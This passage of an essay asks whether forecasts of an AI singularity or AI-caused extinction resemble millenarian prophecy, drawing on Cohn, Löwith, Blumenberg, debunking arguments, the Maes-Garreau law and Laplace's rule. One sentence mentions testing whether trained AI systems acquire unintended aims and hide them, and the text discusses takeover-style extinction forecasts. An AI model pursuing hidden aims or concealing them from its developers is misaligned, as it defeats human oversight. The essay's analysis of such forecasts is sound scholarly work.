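The heroic researcher is a good example of Hughes's messianic bias. But Thelot fills all six stages by combining the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The flawed body and the digital paradise come from Moravec and Kurzweil, and the danger of extinction comes from Yudkowsky and others who warn of it. The whole sequence best fits people who are building AI, fear that it could destroy humanity, and expect abundance if it does not.

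The comparison with millenarian belief does not fit the forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares. Thelot writes that the cataclysm in the AI story is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people can still prevent it, and that if it happens, no rescuer will appear and nothing good will follow for humanity.

The other essayist, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School, asks in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026) why so many people who warn that AI could kill everyone also build it. He compares them to religious believers who find talk of the end reassuring because it shows God's power and they believe they are on God's side. Johnson argues that warnings of extinction similarly make AI seem powerful and inevitable, and that some developers conclude they had better be the ones to build it. One of his examples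 is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon evidently expected to help sell its assistant Alexa+ by showing it killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several imagined ways.

Johnson's explanation fits fairly well with company leaders who warn about AI while continuing to build it. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they want nobody to build superintelligence. Johnson replies, following the writer Adam Becker, that even sincere warnings end up serving the industry, and he compares Yudkowsky with the prophet Jonah, whose prediction of destruction only made people more devoted. But in the Book of Jonah, God spares Nineveh because its people believe the warning and change their ways. Johnson offers no study of how audiences respond to warnings about AI, and a warning could have the effect he describes and still be true.

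### Scoring the forecasts

The table below scores the forecasts against Cohn's five marks of millenarian belief. It also scores the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who argued in 2025 that AI is "normal technology". They expect AI to affect society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control.

| Cohn's mark | Kurzweil's singularity | Extinction forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares | "Normal technology" |
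|---|---|---|---|
| Collective salvation | Partly: he hopes it will be open to all, but people upload one by one | No: everyone dies | No: it brings benefits and harms, not salvation |
| Earthly | Yes: it begins on earth and stays in the physical universe | The disaster is earthly, but nobody is saved | Yes, as with any technology |
| Imminent (soon and sudden) | Soon, by 2045; less clearly sudden | The danger is urgent, but they fix no date | No: the change takes decades |
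| Total | Nearly: it ends ageing and death | The destruction is total, but brings no perfection | No |
| Supernatural agency | No, though the machines are superhuman | No, though the machine is superhuman | No |

Kurzweil's forecast most resembles millenarian belief, but it does not describe a final state of perfection. He says that the singularity will not bring infinite computing power, and he expects further stages after it. His forecast also lacks a supernatural agent, though a superhuman one would count under Wessinger's broader definition.

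Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction forecast has more in common with the fear of nuclear war than with the Book of Revelation. It meets none of Cohn's five marks as he wrote them, because all five describe a salvation. It would fit them well if "catastrophe" replaced "salvation", but Hughes found very few religious movements that expected an end with nothing good after it. Even in the Norse Ragnarök, which he calls the most depressing religious eschatology, a new earth appears and a few gods and people survive. He thinks that belief in an end without redemption became popular only in more secular times, and that such threats have multiplied since the invention of nuclear weapons.

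Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions score very low, so the test does not classify every prediction about AI as millenarian. But the score is low because the two men expect AI to change the world less, and more slowly, than Kurzweil does. Since that is what they and Kurzweil disagree about, the score cannot be used to decide who is right.

The same test gives awkward results for expectations outside AI. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within about ten years. Its planners expected something collective, earthly and imminent: all of humanity would soon be free of the disease. They were right, as the last natural case occurred in 1977 and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. A critic could fairly object that this expectation was not "total" in Cohn's sense, because ending one disease does not transform all of life.

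Fear of nuclear war scores nearly the same as the extinction forecast on Cohn's marks. A full-scale war could begin within minutes, kill people regardless of their beliefs and destroy civilisation. Hughes says that this fear, unlike fear of a prophesied supernatural event, is "grounded in all-too-real possibility". Governments already have nuclear weapons, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. That difference is important, but it concerns the evidence, which Cohn's marks do not measure.

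Climate change scores lower because scientists usually describe a gradual process that harms some places much more than others. Campaigners who speak of a last deadline before civilisation collapses would score higher, even if they relied on the same measurements. So the score can depend on how someone presents a danger as well as on the danger itself. The test is good at distinguishing sudden, total changes from slow, partial ones, but it cannot show whether an expectation is well-founded.

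### Differences and replies

Defenders of the prediction say it differs from millenarian belief because it rests on a physical mechanism, either Good's loop of self-improving machines or Kurzweil's measured improvements in computing. Critics can answer that many millenarians also claimed to have a mechanism. Marxists believed they had found scientific laws of history, and some UFO believers expected to be rescued by spacecraft that obeyed the laws of physics. Defenders therefore need evidence about machines to show that their mechanism works.

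Geraci concedes part of this point. Because people can measure technical progress, he considers extrapolating from it at least more promising than trusting a vision in the night. But he objects that exponential growth cannot last for ever, and that extrapolations leave out surprises, economic constraints and shortages of materials. He also doubted that the advances of his time led anywhere near godlike machines, citing warehouse robots and the software that Kurzweil's team at Google was developing to suggest short replies to emails. His objection about limits to growth still applies, but these examples have dated. By 2026, Thelot's summary of the AI scenario could begin with systems "roughly as smart as PhDs", a description that goes back to OpenAI's own publicity.

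Another claimed difference is that machines would not separate the righteous from the wicked. In the excerpt in ThePrint, Geraci quotes a description of apocalyptic writing as dividing "children of light from children of darkness". The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would kill everyone, including the people who had warned against it.

Moravec's forecast does contain a kind of sorting. He wrote that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and that this might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on earth. Hughes reads this as damnation for late adopters. Thelot similarly complains that, at present, only people with enough money and the right connections would be able to upload their minds or leave the planet. But people who adopt a technology late, or cannot afford it, have not been judged wicked. Thelot's complaint is about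 unequal access, which critics also raise about ordinary medicine.

Defenders also point out that the extinction forecast is conditional on what people do. Johnson answers that religious prophecies are often conditional too, since God will spare people if they are faithful, much as humanity will survive if developers align AI with human values. The groups Wojcik calls avertive also thought they could prevent disaster, but Lueken's followers relied on prayer, whereas an international halt would directly stop people from building the machine. Kurzweil is less able to use this defence because he is fatalistic.

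Finally, defenders say that their claims are open to test, and Kurzweil has published dates that anyone can check. But a prophecy can be specific without having good evidence behind it. Lindsey also invited his readers to judge predictions by their record. He argued that the life of Jesus had fulfilled hundreds of ancient prophecies, and that readers should therefore trust the rest. He suggested that the last events could take place within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948.

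If the extinction forecast came true, nobody would survive to record it. But researchers can test some of the forecast's premises beforehand, such as whether training gives AI systems aims that their developers did not intend, and whether the systems hide those aims. Clemmensen's claim that people can know nothing about the world after the singularity cannot be tested in this way.

### AI inside Christian prophecy

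Some Christians believe AI is part of the last days. In a 2026 column for the *Wall Street Journal*, also published in Mint, Tim Higgins described a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and explained how AI surveillance could play a part in the events in Revelation. He said he was ready for the Rapture but worried about people who were not.

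Hutchinson does not want to slow AI down. He hopes it will find cures for diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that America should not let China get ahead. He also told Higgins that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. So secular warnings about AI strengthen their belief in a prophecy that most of the people giving the warnings do not believe.

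The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, also discussed the Antichrist in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to press reports, he argued that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science and would win power by promising safety from catastrophe. He named Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, as an example. Thelot instead compares the Antichrist with the superintelligence itself.

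Other religious leaders discuss AI in biblical terms without linking it to a timetable for the end of the world. In an encyclical of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV compared the ambitions behind AI with the Tower of Babel, which people built to reach heaven and make themselves secure. He warned against pride and dehumanisation, and a reader could accept that warning without expecting the world to end soon.

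## Does it matter where the belief comes from?

Critics who compare the singularity to the millennium usually also explain the similarity. Some trace the prediction to Jewish and Christian teaching about the last days, and others to the fear of death or the wish for importance or money. These explanations could be right even if the singularity happens as predicted, so a critic who offers one still has to show why it is a reason to doubt the prediction.

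### Progress and the last days

The philosopher Karl Löwith made the best-known argument for a religious origin in *Meaning in History* (1949), which held that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology in secular form.

He summarised the argument in *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*. Greek historians modelled history on nature, where things grow and decay, and did not expect history as a whole to lead anywhere. When the Roman general Scipio destroyed Carthage, he reflected that Rome would one day meet the same end, and the historian Polybius admired him for it. Jews and Christians expected God to bring history to a conclusion that would give meaning to everything before it.

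Löwith placed the change from providence to progress between two books. Bishop Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681) presented history from the creation to Charlemagne as the work of God. Voltaire's *Essay on the Manners and Mind of Nations* (1756) continued from Charlemagne and replaced God's will with human reason. Voltaire was attacking the religious view, but Löwith thought that Voltaire and his successors still relied on it, because they needed a future goal to make sense of the past. Modern people, he wrote, are "still Jews and Christians, however little we may think of ourselves in those terms".

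Löwith's thesis fits Kurzweil well, though Löwith was not writing about machines. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first is physics and chemistry, and in the last the universe "wakes up".

Hans Blumenberg thought Löwith was wrong about where the idea of progress came from. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966), he pointed out that Christians expected the end to break into history from outside, while believers in progress expect the future to grow out of what people are already doing. For most of the Christian era, people also feared the Last Judgement more than they hoped for it, which gave them little reason to build a better world.

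Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to a more ordinary source in the seventeenth century. Once scientists no longer had to accept Aristotle's authority, they began to see knowledge as something built up over generations by following a method. Writers and artists stopped treating ancient works as perfect models for all time. People concluded from these experiences that progress was possible, and later extended the idea to technology and society.

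Blumenberg still had to explain why philosophers such as Hegel and Marx wrote as though progress were inevitable and the whole of history led up to it. He argued that Christianity had claimed to explain all of history, from the creation to the Judgement, and that people who no longer accepted this explanation still felt they ought to have one. They turned to the idea of progress, but it was too limited to explain so much, so they expanded it into a law of history. He called this process "reoccupation" because new ideas take over the position of old ones without inheriting their content.

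If he is right, people can reject the stretched idea and keep the modest one. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines is modest in this sense, because it does not require history to have a goal. Kurzweil's six epochs answer the question that Christianity left behind, so a critic can fairly object to them on that ground, but the objection does not apply to Good's argument.

Although they disagreed, Löwith and Blumenberg both thought that without Christianity, people would not have asked where history as a whole was going. Blumenberg also accused Löwith of "substantialism", which roughly means treating eschatology as a substance that stays the same beneath its modern forms. Detlaf's *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique* defends Löwith against this charge.

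### What would show descent

Blumenberg also asked what people have to prove when they claim that a modern idea is a secularised religious one. He took his model from law, where "secularisation" meant the seizure of church property, as when German princes divided up many bishoprics in 1803. To prove such a seizure, someone has to identify the property and show that the Church was its rightful first owner and that the other side took it without the Church's consent.

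Showing that an idea came from religion requires finding a particular belief that began there and tracing how it reached the people who hold it now. A general hope for a better world is too vague to count. Blumenberg added that if people could have reached an idea through reason alone, its earlier religious use shows only that two lines of thought converged.

When two manuscripts share the same odd mistakes, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied the same faulty text. Shared correct wording is much weaker evidence of copying. The same reasoning applies to singularity predictions. Any forecast of a great change has a before and an after, so sharing these with the Book of Revelation is poor evidence that the forecast derives from it. Shared features that the forecast does not need are better evidence. Good's reasoning does not require the dead to return, yet Moravec and Kurzweil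 both expected machines to bring them back. This is not conclusive, because people who have lost a parent may want that even if the Bible has not influenced them.

### Histories of the hope

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble made the broadest claim that modern hopes for technology descend from religious ones. He argued that in the ninth century the theologian John Scotus Eriugena began to treat the mechanical arts as a way for people to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble traced this hope through medieval monks, Roger Bacon and Francis Bacon to the people who developed nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering. Many of these developers were devout and explained their work in religious terms, which is better evidence of descent than a resemblance between religious and technological stories. But Noble's examples also show that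 the religious origin of a hope reveals little about whether the technology will work. Some of the engineers who succeeded in sending people to the moon had religious hopes for space travel.

*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) begins the modern story with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a novel about an island governed by scientists who try to prolong life, restore youth and make new species. It then traces the hope of conquering death through Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin to the Marxist scientists of the 1920s and eventually the Extropians.

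He says that Enlightenment thinkers took their aspirations from religious millennialists and tried to achieve them through science. But he finds the same aspirations in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero goes in search of immortality, and in a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom without war where people live for 80,000 years. If other cultures have had this hope, some of them before Christianity, then someone who wants to live much longer need not have got the idea from Christianity.

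Coenen's *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (2014) traces a narrower history, which comes closer to what Blumenberg asked for because it follows writers who influenced one another. It starts with Winwood Reade, a British explorer and freethinker. In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), Reade predicted that science would transform the human body and invent immortality, and that people would go on to conquer the universe. He rejected Christianity but called this work a "Sacred Cause". Reade influenced H. G. Wells. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal then developed Wells's visions of the future.

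Bernal, a physicist and communist, had been a fervent Catholic as a boy. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery and joining their brains into larger minds, which he compared to angels. He wrote that even the least religious people cherish the idea of some superhuman event that will bring the universe "to perfection or destruction". But he thought people could now see the future as a result of their own actions.

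Bernal is an unusually clear case of descent from religion, since he had a religious upbringing, used religious language and noticed the connection himself. However, he and his predecessors also drew on Darwin. Wells told the Royal Institution in 1902 that evolution had shown that "man is not final", and that nobody could any longer believe in a "millennial settlement" in which society reached perfection and stopped. He therefore had a biological reason to reject part of the millenarian picture. Coenen, borrowing from Blumenberg, accordingly treats transhumanism as a symptom of the strain people put on the idea of progress when they expect it to satisfy eschatological hopes.

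Later transhumanists had sources that Bernal did not. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, emphasises cybernetics, a post-war science that described animals and machines as systems that use information to adjust their behaviour. Cybernetics encouraged transhumanists to think of a mind as information that could run on something other than a brain. Farman objects that scholars such as Geraci, who read transhumanism as an extension of Christian ideas about apocalypse and salvation, leave out what is new in it.

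Farman prefers the approach of Jon Bialecki, who studied Mormon transhumanists. Bialecki says Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme". Both include the belief that people can become gods, for instance, and some Mormons noticed this existing likeness and built on it. Finding people who hold both Mormon and transhumanist beliefs therefore does not show that one set of beliefs produced the other.

Geraci also compared countries. If Christianity shaped Western hopes for machines, people in a country with different religions should think about machines differently. He found that in Japan, Shinto and Buddhism allow both natural and manufactured objects to be sacred. In 1928 some Japanese people offered prayers to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. When companies began installing industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them.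 The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", though he did not claim to know that they would ever be conscious. These practices and beliefs don't involve leaving the body or escaping to a virtual heaven.

Geraci's comparison is good evidence that religion affects how people receive robots. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because he compared a whole country's attitudes with the books of a few Western authors, and Japan and America differ in many ways besides religion. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed forecasts directly in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), asking machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asian respondents expected a 50% chance of this within 30 years, and North Americans within 74. If a Christian inheritance were the main reason researchers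 expected machines to overtake people soon, the North Americans should have given the earlier date.

*AI and the American Millennial Imagination* (2026), a post on William Benzon's blog, traces a line of descent within the United States from the Puritans to today's AI companies, by way of the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, and the 1960s counterculture. Benzon explains that ChatGPT wrote the text at his request after a long conversation. Most of the argument rests on a shared "structure", the expectation of a decisive break in history, which is evidence that the movements are alike, not that one descended from another. The account of the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1960s is more useful. People hoping for a new consciousness lived there among people designing computers, and publications such as the *Whole Earth Catalog* appealed to both.

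Even so, an American tradition cannot explain the views of Good, Haldane and Bernal, who all worked in Britain, or Bostrom, who grew up in Sweden. Benzon also mentions that the Millerites could only wait for Christ, whereas the people who predict that AI will transform the world are often building it.

### Fear of death, importance and profit

Other critics trace the belief to what people want. *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), the introduction to a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues that people have always longed to escape death, and that believers in the singularity predict the means of doing so "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". It adds that people obsessed with their own mortality would take no comfort in a conscious computer 400 years from now and would want one within 25 years.

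The author of the essay agreed with more of the prediction than its tone suggests. He or she expected computers to become "ridiculously powerful" and thought it only a matter of time before a machine was conscious. Among the contributors, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed that machine consciousness would come, but doubted that anyone now alive would be able to upload their mind. The magazine therefore had expert opinion that the believers were wrong about uploading, and used the fear of death only to explain their mistake.

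Fear of death does not explain the forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect machines to kill them. Critics of that forecast more often suggest that its believers want to feel important or make money. The wish to feel important did attract some early believers, such as Peter McCluskey, an Extropian who imagined one person deciding the outcome.

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball combined importance and profit as explanations for the belief in an essay for Prospect, a British magazine. He was responding to the alarm that followed when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said that his employers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that this estimate was "not unreasonable",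 she replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Ball thought the industry had taught people to respond like this. It could draw on an old tradition of stories about created beings that turn on their makers, from *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and journalists and politicians were badly equipped to question technologists. In his account, the companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. If AI is dangerous because their special genius produced it, every warning is also a compliment to them. He wrote that "boosters" and "doomers" alike proclaim the technology's awesome power.

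This plausibly explains why the warnings get so much attention, but it doesn't explain their origin well. Good published his argument in 1965, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Ball concedes that people in the industry now seem to believe the myth themselves. But if the theory also applies to people who are sincere and people who gain nothing, evidence that some companies profit does little to support it.

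Ball lists disinformation, the displacement of workers and help for people building biological weapons among AI's dangers. But he writes that the real answer to the extinction warnings concerns their "framing", not the numbers. If Hubinger's figure were anywhere near correct, it would matter far more than the framing, so Ball needs a reason to think it is wrong.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Most claims about motive are hard to test, but Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, put one in a form that others could check. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), he recounted how Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds. She compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy and found that the two matched. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope while reporting on the singularity.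 Kelly turned their observation into a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date when the forecaster could still be alive to benefit.

Examples are easy to find. Vinge was 48 when he made his forecast, and his range of dates covered the years when he would be about 60 to 85. He died in 2024. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, but he also fits the law because he expects medicine to keep him alive until then. These examples prove little because nobody picked them at random, and a middle-aged forecaster who names any date in the next thirty years will seem to fit.

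Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, had assembled a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single date. When they knew a forecaster's age, they estimated the person's remaining life expectancy and compared it with the time until the predicted date. If Kelly was right, the predictions should have clustered shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths.

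The predictions did not cluster at the point Kelly had described. Some forecasters named dates long before they could expect to die, and others named dates long after. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. Experts and non-experts gave much the same range of answers, and both groups' answers resembled the predictions that had already failed.

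A preference for dates 15 to 25 years away conflicts with Kelly's law. A thirty-year-old who wanted to be rescued at the last moment would predict AI in about fifty years, and a seventy-year-old in about ten. If both say twenty, they cannot be basing the date on when they expect to die. Twenty years may appeal to forecasters because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it for some time.

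However, the study's database contained only predictions that people had chosen to publish, so it was not a random sample. Maes had looked at people who hoped to upload their minds, while Armstrong and Sotala's forecasters included people without that hope and some who feared AI. Kelly's law might still hold for the hopeful ones. The result is also consistent with the looser claim in IEEE Spectrum that people who fear death want the great event within 25 years, since most forecasters could expect to live that long. But people who were not hoping for immortality could have produced the same pattern.

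### From the cause of a belief to its justification

Suppose a critic could prove that Kurzweil expects the singularity because he is afraid to die. If the critic concluded from this that there will be no singularity, they would be committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false only by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of their experiments.

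A belief that comes from a wish can still be true. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud defined an illusion as a belief in which a wish is a prominent motive, but he added that illusions need not be false. A girl of modest family may believe that a prince will marry her, and a few such girls have been right. Freud thought it much less likely that the Messiah would come and found a golden age. Since both beliefs involved a wish, he had to judge how likely each event was.

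A belief's historical origins are also no evidence of whether it is true. If Löwith and Noble are right, the hope that doctors will conquer disease has the same religious origins as the hope for superhuman machines, yet doctors have conquered several diseases. Kurzweil once told More that he suspected the borrowing went the other way, but he could accept Löwith and Noble's history in full without changing his forecast.

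Critics can avoid the fallacy with a more careful argument. Philosophers call it a debunking argument, and Guy Kahane set out its general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). It aims to show that a belief is unjustified, which is a weaker conclusion than that it is false. Applied to machines, with its assumptions written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People expect the predicted transition because of some cause, such as the fear of death or a picture of history inherited from Christianity.
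2. That cause would have led them to expect it whether or not it was coming.
3. They have no other evidence good enough to support the expectation.
4. Therefore, their expectation is unjustified.

Someone who relies on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has no good reason to believe that the room is at 20 degrees, even if it is, because the thermometer would show 20 at any temperature. The argument about singularity believers likewise depends on showing that they would have kept their belief whatever the evidence had been.

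The first premise is true of some people but not others. A religious inheritance helps explain Bernal's belief, but Good's reasoning shows little sign of one beyond a joke about a god from the machine. A critic who traces Bernal's belief to religion has therefore debunked, at most, what Bernal believed.

The second premise seems plausible for the fear of death, which has nothing to do with how computers work. But people feared death just as much in 1500 without expecting machines to cure it, so something else must explain why some people now expect machines to cure death. An obvious candidate is what computers have become able to do. A critic can answer that people attach their wish to escape death to whatever they most admire at the time, and so once trusted alchemists and now trust programmers. That would explain why they chose computers even if there were no evidence that computers could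 cure death.

Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky's record contains evidence for both. In 1996 he refused to let any "merely human mind" argue against the singularity, as one would expect of someone whose belief doesn't respond to evidence. But he later went from hoping for the machines to fearing them, a change that a wish for salvation would be unlikely to produce, though a critic might say that he still gets to live at the most important moment in history. Whether forecasters in general respond to evidence has to be judged from their records rather than their motives.

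Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. Someone may come to a belief through fear and later find good evidence for it, just as Kekulé found support for his ring. To show that believers in the transition have no such evidence, a critic must examine what they offer, such as the trends in computing, the behaviour of present systems and the argument for an intelligence explosion. The critic would have to do this even without mentioning fear or religion. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer who attacked Haldane's visions in his novels, coined the term "Bulverism" for skipping this step, that is, assuming an opponent is wrong and explaining only how the mistake came about.

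Motives do matter when people have to take a claim on trust. Viewers who heard Hinton endorse a figure above 10 per cent could not check it, since nobody had shown them a calculation. They had to rely on his judgement, so they could reasonably ask what he knew and what he stood to gain. Ball has good reason to complain that interviewers fail to ask. A stake in the answer is a reason to give someone's word less weight, as with a drug company's opinion of its own drug, but not to ignore an argument or experiment that others can check.

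The same questions apply to sceptics. A company that sells AI may profit if the public finds the technology awe-inspiring, but it may also profit if legislators think it too ordinary to regulate. People who fear an idea can protect themselves by finding it ridiculous. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, the first reason given for a mere journalist to question Kurzweil's belief that some people alive today will live indefinitely is "Because we all know it's wrong." The essay later mentions flaws in Kurzweil's neuroscience, but that first reason is a feeling, and feelings on either side may have causes unrelated to the evidence.

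Alan Turing noticed the sceptics' motive long before people began predicting the singularity. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he listed nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The "Heads in the Sand" objection was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that machines cannot do it. He suspected that intellectuals felt this most strongly because they valued the power of thinking more than other people did and based their belief in human superiority on it. He offered them consolation instead of a refutation. He answered the other objections, such as the one from mathematical logic, on their merits rather than using this motive to dismiss them.

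## Do past failed prophecies count against the prediction?

Even without knowing the forecasters' motives, critics can argue that we should expect the singularity prediction to fail because earlier religious prophecies did. The mathematician Michael Stifel calculated that Judgement Day would begin at eight in the morning on 19 October 1533. The Millerites expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. In 2025 a South African pastor, Joshua Mhlakela, announced that the Rapture would come in late September, and people on TikTok posted tips for those who would be left behind.

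*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, attributes a version of this argument to Ryan Briggs. Briggs observed that prophets have often announced that gods would destroy the world or that everything in it would change, and that no such announcement is known to have come true. Stifel's skill as a mathematician did not make his date any better, which weakens the possible reply that today's arguments are much more sophisticated.

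The argument relies on a respectable forecasting method called the outside view. Forecasters estimate how likely something is from the record of similar cases (the reference class) and ignore the details of the case at hand. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar past work, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by relying on that record instead of their plans.

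Around 2010, a contributor to an online forum that Yudkowsky had founded applied the method to the singularity. He said that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and beliefs in almost omnipotent beings each formed a huge class with a success rate of zero. Predictions that relied on technology nobody was close to having did only slightly better, he said. He could not understand why people who prided themselves on their rationality thought the singularity was likely, and he challenged them to find a class of cases in which such predictions usually came true.

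### What 200 failures imply

A record of only failures does not make a future success impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability that the next trial will succeed is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This rule assumes that every possible success rate is equally likely before the first trial. It gives a probability of one half before any trials and one third after a single failure, and the probability keeps falling with each further failure without reaching zero.

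Thelot's list of failed dates has more than 200 entries. With 200 failures and no success, Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 per cent.

That figure is only a starting point, because people may know things about the new prophecy that set it apart from the old ones. The simplest way to include such evidence is to use odds. A chance of 1 in 202 means odds of 1 to 201. Updating them means multiplying them by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true to how likely it would be if the prediction were false. Evidence about 22 times as likely if the prediction is true changes the odds to 1 to 9, or a 10 per cent chance. A ratio of 201 makes the odds even, or a 50 per cent chance.

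For example, suppose that 90 out of 100 worlds on the way to a machine-driven transformation would show a certain kind of progress in computing by now, and that only 4 out of 100 other worlds would. That progress would be 22.5 times as likely in the first group, which is enough to raise the probability of the transformation to 10 per cent. A single observation would raise it to even odds only if fewer than one in 200 of the other worlds showed the same thing. Several weaker pieces of evidence could also reach even odds together, since their ratios multiply, but only if they are independent, unlike the opinions of ten experts who have all read the same book.

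The evidence must also be of a kind the failed prophets lacked. Sincere conviction does not raise the odds, because the Millerites were sincere. Nor does a general sense that events are speeding up, since in almost every century some people have seen signs of the end in their own wars and plagues. Research on actual machines could raise the odds if its results would be surprising in a world where no transition was coming.

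Even a 0.5 per cent chance that a forecast of extinction is right would be too high to ignore, since most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1 in 202 chance of crashing.

### Counting the prophecies

Laplace's rule treats each prophecy as a separate trial, but many of the prophecies were not separate. A long tradition held that the world would last 6,000 years from its creation. The Scottish clergyman John Cumming calculated that this period would end in 1862. The Jehovah's Witnesses published articles pointing to the autumn of 1975, and the chronology of the seventeenth-century archbishop James Ussher puts the end in 1997. These dates assume different years for the creation, but if the 6,000-year rule is false, all three fail for the same reason. Some prophets also appear on such lists several times. Harold Camping set six dates between 1994 and 2011.

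The fewer independent failures there are, the less they show:

| Independent failures | Laplace's estimate for the next prophecy | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 202 (0.5%) | 22 | 201 |
| 50 | 1 in 52 (1.9%) | 5.7 | 51 |
| 10 | 1 in 12 (8.3%) | 1.2 | 11 |

Nobody knows which row is right, because nobody has a rule for deciding when two prophecies are different enough to count separately. A critic can fairly reply that no row contains a success.

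The reason the prophecies failed also matters. The outside view works when cases that look alike also have similar causes. Students who miss one deadline, for example, usually bring the same habits to the next. Stifel and Cumming failed because the numbers they took from scripture have no connection with what happens in the world. More failures of that kind would confirm that such calculations are useless, but would not be evidence about computers.

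However, past failures are also evidence about the people who make predictions. Forecasters of machine intelligence have the same kind of brain as Stifel, and may be just as prone to overconfidence and just as pleased to be living at the turning point of history. This makes the failures a good reason to distrust a forecaster's feeling of certainty, but a much weaker reason to distrust a measurement.

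### "Reference class tennis"

Other people on the forum responded with classes that gave a very different answer. One class was things that people had said science would never do, such as build flying machines, turn one element into another or travel to other planets. Another was enormous changes in society. They said the Industrial Revolution and the internet had each brought a new world.

The Industrial Revolution is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the original claim was about whether predictions of a new world come true, and hardly anyone in 1750 predicted the coming factories and railways. The example does show that the world can change completely without being predicted, so failed prophecies do not mean that the future will resemble the present.

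Yudkowsky classed the contributor's scepticism with the belief that the future will be just like the past, which he said had never been right either. Somebody pointed out that this was unfair, because a person who denies that a singularity will occur is claiming only that this particular change will not happen, not that everything will stay the same.

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with a class of past events that favours its own view. Robin Hanson compared the arrival of superhuman machines with the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made the economy grow many times faster. He extrapolated from these to an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origins of life and of human intelligence. He observed that people would only be able to say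 afterwards which comparison had been right. If nothing happened, as the sceptic seemed to expect, they would say that the whole affair had resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Forecasters outside this dispute have also had trouble choosing a reference class. A contributor to *by what metric do you judge a reference class* gives the example of a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, comes from Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Each of these facts puts Josh in a different class, and nothing about him determines which class someone should use to predict his behaviour. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting, argues that if the choice of an outside view is subjective, it begins to look like "inside-views all the way down", since forecasters use their own judgement about the details to choose the class.

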